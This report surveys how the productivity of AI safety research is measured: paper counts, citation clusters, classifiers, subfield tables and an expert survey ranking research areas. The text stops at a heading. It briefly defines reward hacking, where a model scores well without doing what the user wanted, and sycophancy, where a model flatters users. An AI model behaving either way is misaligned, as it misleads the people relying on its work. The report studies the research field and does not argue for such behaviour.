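# Measuring and Forecasting the Productivity of AI Safety Research

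## What research productivity means

AI safety research aims to identify, prevent or reduce harmful or unintended behaviour of artificial intelligence systems. Some of it tests models for dangerous abilities before release, some tries to explain a model's internal computations, and some proposes rules for the companies that build the models. Research productivity is how much this work produces per unit of input, such as a researcher-year (one person working full time for a year) or a million dollars. Funders, governments and research managers care about it because money spent on one line of safety research can't be spent on another. They also want to forecast which lines will produce results next.

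Productivity is results divided by inputs, so measuring it for AI safety requires deciding which work belongs to the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds no consensus on this. It favours a broad rule that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This rule covers work on bias, misinformation and privacy, which many safety researchers and organisations treat as marginal because they associate the field with catastrophic risks from future systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which maps research literature, counts a paper only if its main subject matter qualifies as AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts papers with a language model, classifies work on social bias in language models as AI ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. The study acknowledges that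 its finding that race research falls under ethics is therefore partly a result of how it defined the categories. Two productivity figures for "AI safety" may thus cover different papers.

### From inputs to reduced risk

Other fields that do research to protect people have faced the same measurement problem. In 2008 a committee of the US National Academies, in *A Model for Evaluating Research and Development Programs*, described the Environmental Protection Agency's research as a chain from inputs to outcomes. Budgets, staff and facilities are the inputs to studies, whose outputs are publications, databases, tools and methods. The ultimate outcomes are results such as cleaner water or better health. The committee added two stages between outputs and ultimate outcomes: knowledge and tools that are ready for use, and their use by regulators, local governments or firms. In one of its examples,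 researchers determine the ecological condition of western streams (an output), a monitoring framework for those streams becomes available, states and tribes adopt a common monitoring design, and ecosystems recover or stay healthy.

A similar chain fits AI safety. Suppose three researchers spend a year and a computing budget on a method for finding hidden goals in a language model. They publish a paper and release the code. A developer runs the code on a new model before release, finds a problem and retrains the model. Users then suffer less harm than they otherwise would have. The table lists the links in this chain and the kinds of measures that cover them. "Uptake" means that developers, regulators or other researchers use a result, beyond citing it.

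| Link | In AI safety | What a measure can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | People, money, computing | Head counts, grant records, spending on computing |
| Outputs | Papers, tools, datasets | Publication counts, software releases |
| Uptake | A developer adopts a test; a regulator writes it into guidance | Company policies, regulations, interviews with users |
| Reduced risk | Fewer or less severe harms than without the research | Incident records, set against an estimate of what would have happened |

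Citations fall somewhere between outputs and uptake. A citation shows that another author mentioned a paper, and sometimes that they built on it. Expert surveys and forecasts can address any link in the chain, but their results are judgements until somebody checks them against a record.

Records of uptake do exist. METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, compared the safety policies of leading developers and found in August 2024 that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such policies. This is good evidence that companies have taken up a safety concept, but it doesn't show which research led them to adopt it or whether the risk went down as a result.

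The last link, to ultimate outcomes, is the one people care about most and the hardest to measure. Lives saved or damage avoided may depend on political and regulatory actions taken long after the research and outside the funding agency's control. For this reason, the National Academies report *Efficiency Metrics Used by Federal Research and Development Programs* does not require a good metric to be linked to ultimate outcomes. Federal guidance already allowed substitutes. For example, a tornado-warning programme is meant to save lives, but its managers may report the number of minutes between the warning and the tornado. The committee also saw an advantage for negative results, which look wasteful when evaluators count only finished products but can be credited for closing off an unproductive line of work. This matters in AI safety, where a convincing demonstration that a safeguard fails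 can be very valuable.

### The economists' definition

Economists have a stricter definition of research productivity, and it starts from the effects of ideas. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide the growth that ideas produce by the effective number of researchers:

research productivity = (growth rate of A) ÷ S

Here A is the thing that the ideas improve, such as the density of computer chips or the yield of a crop, and S is the research effort, measured as all spending on research and development divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. A firm that spends $100 million when such a worker earns $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money went on equipment. Spending is divided by the wage because wages rise as an economy grows. The same team costs more each year, so the ratio of growth in A to dollars spent would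 fall even if researchers were as productive as ever.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip density has grown by a steady 35% a year since 1971, while the effective number of researchers has risen by a factor of 18. Since eighteen times the effort produced the same rate of growth, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or an average of 6.8% a year.

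The trend in research productivity can depend heavily on which research is counted in the denominator. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity for cotton fell by 3.4% a year between 1969 and 2009 if they count only research on seed efficiency, but rose by 1.3% a year if they also count research on crop protection. Studies of AI safety are likely to find different trends in the same way if some define the field narrowly and others broadly.

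The numerator, research output, is even harder to measure. Bloom and colleagues call even the question of what units ideas come in "troublesome", and they use different measures for different cases: percentage growth for chips and crops, the number of newly approved drugs for the pharmaceutical industry, and years of life saved for medicine. In the medical cases they could not break research spending down by disease, so they counted publications as the input. By that measure, each published clinical trial on cancer saved more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one year in 2006. Most measures of AI safety research instead treat papers as the output.

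Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, challenge the inference by measuring research output in patents instead of economic growth. They linked US patents to census records of firms and found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. In their view, Bloom and colleagues assume that growth in ideas turns into growth in output one for one, whereas regulation or market structure may weaken the connection. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. Still, much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Patents are an output of research and economic growth is a much later result, so a field can do well by one measure and badly by the other in the same years.

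### Why AI safety has no agreed numerator

The economists' ratio needs a numerator that people agree to call progress. Several branches of machine learning have one. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay from a member of Anthropic's alignment team, gives examples such as architecture designers trying to lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and performance engineers trying to make systems run faster. Alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems behave as their developers intend, has no comparable measure. The essay gives the example of a fix for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the user wanted. If the fix doesn't also reduce sycophancy, the model's tendency to flatter its users, researchers may not agree that it counts as real progress on alignment. Without a common measure,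 the essay argues, nobody can tell which lines of research are working, and the field defers to a few prominent people who disagree with one another.

The essay proposes a remedy for one subfield, alignment auditing, in which researchers search a model for concerning behaviours or goals. An AI agent would carry out the audit with a new research tool, and researchers would record whether the tool helps it find planted flaws more often. This is a proper and demanding measure of research output. But when the essay appeared, its author knew of only one high-quality test environment for open-ended audits, and a tool that finds planted flaws may miss those that arise naturally. A commenter objected more fundamentally that great science creates new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones. The author replied that a real insight should let someone who has it solve a problem that others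 cannot. This reply is persuasive for a finished insight, but it helps less when a funder must decide this year whether to support an unfinished one. Even a perfect measure of auditing progress would not let that funder compare auditing with research on regulation.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that safety benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on their models, are a good alternative measure. Only 79 of the benchmarks it reviewed, or 38%, tied their definitions to an established framework, outside regulation or societal standard, and 68% relied on single exchanges with a model, unlike the settings in which AI systems do safety-critical work. The review calls the result a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because a test scenario stands in for safety and a number stands in for the behaviour in that scenario. A higher score may therefore reflect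 little more than a better fit to the test.

The productivity of safety research is also hard to measure because much of the research tries to prevent events, some of which have never happened. If an event does not occur, no record shows whether the research prevented it or had no effect. The rarer the event, the longer it takes to gather any statistics.

### Two research areas compared

In practice, most comparisons use papers and citations. Measuring research through publications, authors and citations is called bibliometrics. An invented example of two research areas shows how much the choice of ratio matters.

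| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 100 | 12 |
| Researcher-years | 20 | 4 |
| Citations | 1,000 | 300 |
| Papers per researcher-year | 5 | 3 |
| Citations per paper | 10 | 25 |
| Citations per researcher-year | 50 | 75 |

Area A leads on papers per researcher-year, while area B leads on citations per paper and on citations per researcher-year. Abramo and D'Angelo (2014), in *How do you define and measure research productivity?*, would call B more productive. Bibliometricians usually call papers per researcher "productivity" and citations "impact", but Abramo and D'Angelo argue that a count of papers measures productivity only if every paper has the same value. They use citations as a rough proxy for that value and divide by labour. They require that co-authors share the credit for a paper and that researchers be compared only within a field, because publishing and citation habits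 differ between fields (normalised citation scores try to correct for this). Where data on equipment are missing, they also assume that researchers in the same field have the same resources.

That assumption is doubtful in AI. Suppose a researcher-year costs $200,000, area A needs almost no computing, and area B spent $6 million on computing. Converting all spending into effective researchers, as Bloom and colleagues do, leaves A at 20 researcher-years but raises B from 4 to 34. B's citations per effective researcher-year fall from 75 to about 9, so A, with 50, is ahead again. Automation will make head counts even less informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, partly because existing data may not show whether automation speeds up work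 on capabilities more than work on safety.

All these ratios are averages over past work, but a funder needs to know what the next researcher-year will produce. An area with four researchers can have a high average because they found the easy results first. Bloom and colleagues note that doubling the number of researchers may less than double the flow of ideas, since people duplicate one another's work. Fort and colleagues directly estimate how patenting changes with research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more, although they do not claim that the spending caused the patents. None of these works gives a comparable estimate for AI safety.

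### Portfolios and forecasts

Funders seldom support only one area. A research portfolio is the set of areas that a funder or a field supports, judged as a whole, so a risky project can be worth including alongside safer ones. Judging a portfolio takes several kinds of evidence. For example, *Conducting retrospective impact analysis to inform a medical research charity’s funding strategies* combined existing data from the charity Asthma UK with a survey of researchers and detailed case studies.

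In forecasting, a base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the whole group. If 5 of every 100 research areas grow fast, a forecaster who names ten areas and is right about one has a success rate of 10%, twice the 5% that random picking would achieve on average. Forecast resolution means deciding how a forecast came out, using a rule fixed in advance. For example, someone could resolve a forecast that interpretability's share of papers in a named database will double by 2029, but not a forecast that "interpretability will flourish."

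People disagree about how to compare areas of safety research. Some count and map papers, authors and citations, expecting to find which areas are active and growing. Others would ask experts, who can judge work that is too new or too unusual to show up in the literature. Forecasters want to record predictions and score each one, so that people can earn trust through a good track record. Others would measure effects by checking whether a result changed what a developer, a regulator or another researcher did.

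## Counting and mapping the literature

Supporters of bibliometrics point out that researchers leave a public record. Nearly every paper has a title, an abstract, a date and a list of authors, so an analyst can count the papers on a topic without asking anyone's opinion. Counting also takes little effort. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used a language model to assess how well 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences documented their methods, and people annotated some papers by hand as a check. That is more papers than any panel of experts could read. Other analysts can repeat a count by applying the same rule to the same papers, or to next year's. Counts also don't depend on reputation, since they give a paper by an unknown student the same weight as one from a famous laboratory, while an expert describing the field will think first of the people they know.

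Raw paper counts are misleading when the whole literature is growing. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a topic that went from 12 papers to 120 would have grown tenfold but stayed at about 1% of the total. Analysts therefore prefer the publication share, the number of papers on a topic in a year divided by all papers that year.

The hard part of counting safety papers is finding them, because the leading research repositories have no category for them. A search method's precision is the share of the papers it flags that are about safety, and its recall is the share of all safety papers that it flags. An analyst can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged papers. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed papers could be anywhere in the rest of the literature.

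### Keyword searches

The simplest method is keyword search. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers published between 1985 and 2019. They wrote a query for each topic and adjusted it in Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. For adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a system fail, the phrase "adversarial examples" was enough. For value alignment, a paper had to contain "value alignment" or "alignment problem" as well as "artificial" and "ethics". They found that research increased markedly from 2015 and that interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers, contributed the most growth. They found no significant amount of work on AI policy until 2018.

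The 90% target controls precision but leaves recall unknown. The value-alignment query would miss a technical paper that never mentions ethics. Juric and colleagues also left out verifiability because they could not find a query with clean results, so a keyword count can omit a topic merely because its vocabulary is too ordinary. Even the results that passed the test look odd today. The technical papers appeared most often in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*, and fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms were among the most common keywords. Many of these papers probably made applied models easier to explain, without any particular concern for safety.

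A loose keyword search needs a lot of human screening. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched databases for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates, and found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers, or about 14%. By their criteria, a count of the raw results would have been about seven times too high, though some of the papers they excluded were on topic but applied only to one narrow use of AI.

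### Citation clusters

Researchers working on the same problem may use different words for it, but they tend to cite one another. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore uses citations to build its Map of Science, which sorts publications into research clusters, groups of papers linked by citations and treated as one line of research. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched the map for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be instead of receiving a fixed one.

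They began with keywords from documents that summarised the field, leaving out terms such as "distributional shift" that are common throughout machine learning. They then listed every cluster in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half of the papers were about AI, which gave 42 clusters. They read the titles of 20 to 30 prominent recent papers in each and removed clusters on subjects such as spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and estimated the share of its papers that were relevant, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. They dropped clusters below 40%, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers in total.

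| Area | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
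| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour, feedback or demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% (56% in the appendix) |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% (59% in the appendix) |

Multiplying each cluster's size by its relevance gives roughly 12,400 to 12,700 relevant papers, depending on which of the two sets of figures is right. The 40% cut-off matters little. The most relevant of the five rejected clusters reached only 28%, so any threshold between 28% and 56% would have selected the same eight clusters.

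The choice of clusters matters more. Toner and Acharya found a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI, about 41% of them relevant. It included "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into a technical research agenda. The cluster did not meet their criteria because fewer than half of its papers counted as AI papers. They included the largest reward-learning cluster as a borderline case, though it mostly covers robots that imitate human demonstrations. The method is good at finding established technical communities, but a young field whose papers mostly cite work in other areas may have no cluster of its own.

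Clusters are also hard to reproduce, because new papers add citations that shift the groups. CSET made a major update to the map between the analysis and its publication, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Toner and Acharya could only point readers to the closest matches. Anyone tracking a cluster over time, as later attempts to predict growth do, has to decide when it still counts as the same cluster.

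### A trained classifier

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories, to recognise safety articles. CSET staff first labelled articles by hand and revised the definition as they went. ETO then wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article was about safety, for example from its keywords or year of publication, and kept the rules that reached at least 74% precision on a development set. It used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, and trained the classifier on those labels. After testing the classifier on further articles, ETO ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

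ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Safety research grew by 312% over the period but made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest was growing too. About 30% of the safety articles had an author at an American organisation, 18% at a European one and 12% at a Chinese one. The Chinese share may be too low, since the data omit articles published only in Chinese. ETO also found that safety articles were cited more on average than other AI articles.

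These figures depend on ETO's deliberately broad definition of safety research, which covers work that tries to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions in the real world with minimal adverse side effects. The definition includes research on robustness, explainability, bias, and systems that work well with people. It usually excludes most privacy research, much public-policy work and all research agendas. A paper about making an image classifier work on blurry photographs could therefore count, while one that sets out the main open problems in controlling advanced AI might not. ETO warns that its numbers are estimates and that its own classifier sometimes flags irrelevant articles.

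### Language models as readers

A language model can apply a written definition to each paper without learning from labelled examples, and it can use context to tell different meanings of a word apart. A search for "alignment" will find papers about lining up two images as well as papers about making an AI system follow human values.

A count published in 2026 used this method on all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. *Whose Safety?* used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten venues, adding conferences on AI ethics and language processing as well as AAAI, a general AI conference. A cheap first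 stage screened every paper and kept doubtful cases. A model then reread the candidates with longer instructions and kept only papers for which safety was at least as important as their other goals, which reduced 3,172 safety candidates to 2,182. Reserving the detailed reading for candidates cut the cost by about 81%.

| Year | Three conferences | Ten venues, *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) | Not covered |
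| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%), before NeurIPS | Not covered |

The two columns differ a lot in the number of papers, but the shares are almost the same, and both jump between 2023 and 2024. This agreement is limited evidence because the two counts have much in common. Both used DeepSeek models and relied on titles and abstracts, their four classes are nearly identical, and they share three conferences. The agreement suggests that the result is stable under this particular definition, but not that the definition is right.

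*Whose Safety?* includes a check with a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of first-screen decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89. The models agreed less often, 85% of the time, on whether safety or ethics was central enough to confirm a paper, and kappa was 0.46. One author then judged the disagreements, siding with the original model in 29 of 34 cases on centrality but only 12 of 30 from the first screen. All 18 first-screen errors were papers that the original model should have dropped. Wrongly keeping a paper is the better error in a first screen, because the second stage can remove it. The check would not catch mistakes that both models made.

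### Which subfields publish

Both counts also sorted safety papers into similar sets of subfields. The table covers 2019 to 2026 for the three conferences and 2020 to 2025 for the ten venues.

| Subfield | What it studies | Three conferences | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models arrive at their answers | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 398 |
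| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs designed to cause failure | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers to misuse | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests for abilities such as cyberattack | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | Watching systems for signs of trouble | 53 | 18 |
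| Multi-agent safety | Risks when several AI systems interact | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead their overseers | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | Theory of goal-directed systems | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | Rules for developers and users | 26 | 21 |
| Control | Limiting harm from a model that works against its developers | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 | 6 |
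| Model organisms | Models given a flaw on purpose for study | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | Help with biological weapons | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Tests for harmful or unfair outputs | No such category | 91 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | Outside inspection of systems | No such category | 13 |

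Interpretability is the largest area in both counts, and a few areas account for most of the papers. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the papers counted in *Whose Safety?*. These venues publish few papers on the risks that feature most in public warnings. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for 28 papers in *Whose Safety?* and 101 in the three-conference count.

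The smaller counts are not very reliable. Those for dangerous-capability evaluations differ by a factor of five, perhaps because *Whose Safety?* has a separate category for other evaluations and does not cover 2026. The counts for red-teaming and adversarial robustness also differ widely, although the two areas together come to 584 papers in one count and 549 in the other. The models seem to have classified similar sets of papers under the two areas combined, but divided them differently between the two.

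Trends within safety are less certain still. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. *Whose Safety?* instead finds that interpretability and closely related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. The results may differ partly because *Whose Safety?* classifies robustness in narrow image models as reliability research, not safety. The early years also contain very few papers, so reclassifying five or six changes which area is largest.

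A topic's share of papers can mislead a funder even when the labels are right. Agent foundations produced roughly as many safety papers in 2025 (about eight of 1,282) as in 2020 (six of 34), but its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the rest of the field grew.

### How large the field is

Published estimates of safety's share of AI research run from under 1% to about 8%, and one keyword search gives 12%. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched titles and abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main computational-linguistics conferences. Their safety terms included "harm", "threat", "risk" and "jailbreak", and they added terms for subjects such as toxicity, fairness and misinformation. They found more than 2,000 papers for 2025, too many to check by hand, so they made some search terms more specific instead.

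In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, searched them for 216 safety and ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

| Source | Method | Literature covered | Safety's share |
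|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Citation clusters | About 1.9 million papers in AI clusters, to 2021 | 0.8% |
| ETO | Trained classifier | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords, then a language model | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2.8%, or 3.4% with mixed papers |
| *Whose Safety?* | Language model | Ten venues, 2020–2025 | 3.1% overall, 6.4% in 2025 |
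| Three-conference count | Language model | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Keywords | Major AI and language conferences, 2025 | About 12% |

Much of this spread comes from differences in dates. The 8.3% conference share is four times ETO's 2%, but ETO's data end in 2023 and the high conference shares all come from later. The gap therefore doesn't show that safety makes up a larger share of papers at elite conferences than in AI research as a whole. Over 2019 to 2023, the three-conference count has 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or just under 1%, which is less than half of ETO's figure for nearly the same years.

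How a study defines safety greatly affects its count, even when the papers are the same. *Whose Safety?* matched 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller called safety, *Whose Safety?* put only 27% in its own safety class. It put 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning, and most of the rest in ethics. The two studies agreed 81% of the time on ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller follow an older and broader agenda in which robustness and uncertainty estimation are safety problems, while *Whose Safety?* follows the policies of companies that build the most capable models. Both definitions are defensible, because a funder who wants to reduce accidents with today's systems would want the broader count, while one concerned with loss of control over future systems would want the narrower one.

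The definition of safety research affects how fast it appears to grow relative to AI research as a whole, as well as how large it appears. Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords matched about 600 papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, so by their measure safety's share rose by a third by 2025. In the three-conference count, it rose about sixfold over the same years, from 1.0% to 6.1%. The venues differ slightly, but a more likely reason for the difference is that papers on fairness, toxicity and misinformation were already common in 2022, whereas papers on the alignment and misuse of highly capable models were not.

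The effect of the database is harder to isolate, because the studies with the widest coverage also use different definitions and years. Toner and Acharya divide their count of safety papers by a huge body of AI literature, which presumably includes many papers that apply AI in other fields and have no reason to discuss safety. Conference counts leave most of those papers out of the denominator. The choice of conferences barely affects safety's share under the narrow definition. When *Whose Safety?* drops its three ethics venues, safety's share in 2025 stays at 6.4%, while the share for ethics falls from 6.0% to 4.2%.

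### From counts to funding decisions

A funder can use counts by subfield to see where published work is concentrated and who is producing it. For the three-conference count, the compilers also searched the full text of safety papers for a fixed list of safety organisations and funders, and a language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a confirmed link. Linked papers rose from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers with no confirmed link to these organisations. This gives funders reason to ask whether the field still needs help attracting people, or whether money would do more to improve the work of those already there.

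Rankings of organisations are less informative because they depend on how credit is given. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, led the most papers (48), followed by the Canadian institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). But fellowship programmes were credited even if they appeared only in the acknowledgements, while a company was credited only if its own researchers led the paper. When any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Open Philanthropy received 120 acknowledgements, far more than any other philanthropic funder. Acknowledgements don't show how much money a project received, so these figures can't be used to calculate papers per dollar.

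Maps of authorship can show how separate two communities are. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, and concluded that the link depends on a few people. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and would appear between almost any two groups of authors in it. A funder could still use such a map to find people who work in both communities.

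Language models can also classify papers by the kind of evidence they use. In *Whose Safety?*, 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. This could help a funder identify missing types of research, not just missing topics. Because the model was given only titles and abstracts, it would miss a small user study reported only in the body of a paper.

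These studies don't measure productivity, because they include no head counts or spending by subfield. The three-conference count has about 12 times as many papers on interpretability as on dangerous-capability evaluations. But if interpretability used more than 12 times as many researcher-years, evaluation research produced more papers per researcher-year.

Papers also differ in value, which is why Abramo and D'Angelo objected to counting them. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that the need to publish leads researchers to favour problems on which they expect quick progress, especially where datasets and benchmarks already exist. They have not tested this interpretation, but it is plausible, and it would mean that counts partly measure how easy a topic is to publish on. Toner and Acharya raise a similar worry about adversarial examples, whose prestige may have drawn attention away from other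 robustness problems, so a large count may show that an area is crowded rather than productive.

A small count is just as ambiguous. Nine papers on control in eight years might mean that funders have neglected a promising area, that the area is new, or that its researchers mostly publish outside conferences. To find out which, a funder would have to ask people who know the work.

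## Expert judgement and research portfolios

Specialists can provide information that paper counts lack. They can often tell why an area such as control has few papers. They can also judge how relevant a problem is to the harms a funder wants to prevent, how hard it is, and whether enough people already work on it.

Funders also have to divide a budget among several areas, so they need to know more than which one is best. The value of work in one area often depends on work in another. Better monitoring of AI agents, for example, is worth more if someone is also working out what a company should do when the monitor raises an alarm. An expert can take such links into account and explain them, and the funder can then challenge the explanation.

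### A survey of 105 research areas

Expert groups have published many lists of priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has chapters on risk assessment and on developing trustworthy, secure and reliable systems. A funder who can't pay for everything on such a list needs a ranking. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides one based on ratings from 53 researchers.

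O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, leaving out policy work. Between December 2024 and March 2025, respondents chose the categories they knew and gave each area two ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, they rated the claim that solving the area's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated the claim that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score is the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25. The table shows the top six areas and some lower ones.

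| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
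| 4 | Monitoring and overseeing AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
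| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

This ranking looks very different from the paper counts. Experts put several kinds of dangerous-capability testing near the top, though the conference counts included few papers on it. Interpretability has the most papers of any safety subfield, but its parts ranked differently. Validating and applying interpretability methods came 13th, far ahead of feature and circuit analysis.

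Multiplying the two scores would give the value of a $10 million grant if importance measured the value of solving a problem and tractability measured the fraction of it that the grant would solve. But the scores record levels of agreement. A respondent who strongly agrees that two areas are important gives both a 5, even if solving one would prevent ten times as much harm as solving the other.

The exact ranks are also fragile. The survey collected 546 assessments, or about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues left out of the ranking 29 areas that had too few ratings, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Three people rated the top area's importance, and all of them answered 5. If one of them had answered 4, the area would have ranked third, and an answer of 3 would have put it sixth. The published list of the 15 most promising areas also doesn't follow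 the survey's rule, which required an average of at least 4 on both importance and tractability. Two areas on the list average below 4 on tractability, and under the rule the areas ranked 16th and 19th would have replaced them.

Respondents disagreed much more about some areas than others. On a five-point scale, the variance is about 4 when half the raters answer 1 and half answer 5. Verifiable architectures had variances of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, so raters were split between enthusiasts and sceptics, which the averages don't show. Hidden capabilities had variances of only 0.38 and 0.20 among 16 raters, so its sixth-place ranking is better supported than the first-place one. A funder should look into a split before trusting the average, because the enthusiasts may know of an approach that the sceptics haven't seen.

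The size of the hypothetical grant also matters. Respondents considered access control extremely important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which announces a 2026 research agenda informed by more than 20 experts, similarly reports that the most cost-effective priorities were shared resources such as assessment protocols, while the most important ones tended to need governments or large institutions. A government with $500 million might therefore choose quite different areas from a foundation with $10 million.

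Surveying more people helps only if they answer the funder's question. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. Its 272 participants assessed risks and the sectors most exposed to them. Those assessments aren't enough to choose which research to fund, because a severe risk can still be a poor target for research if nobody has a promising approach.

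### Rating neglect

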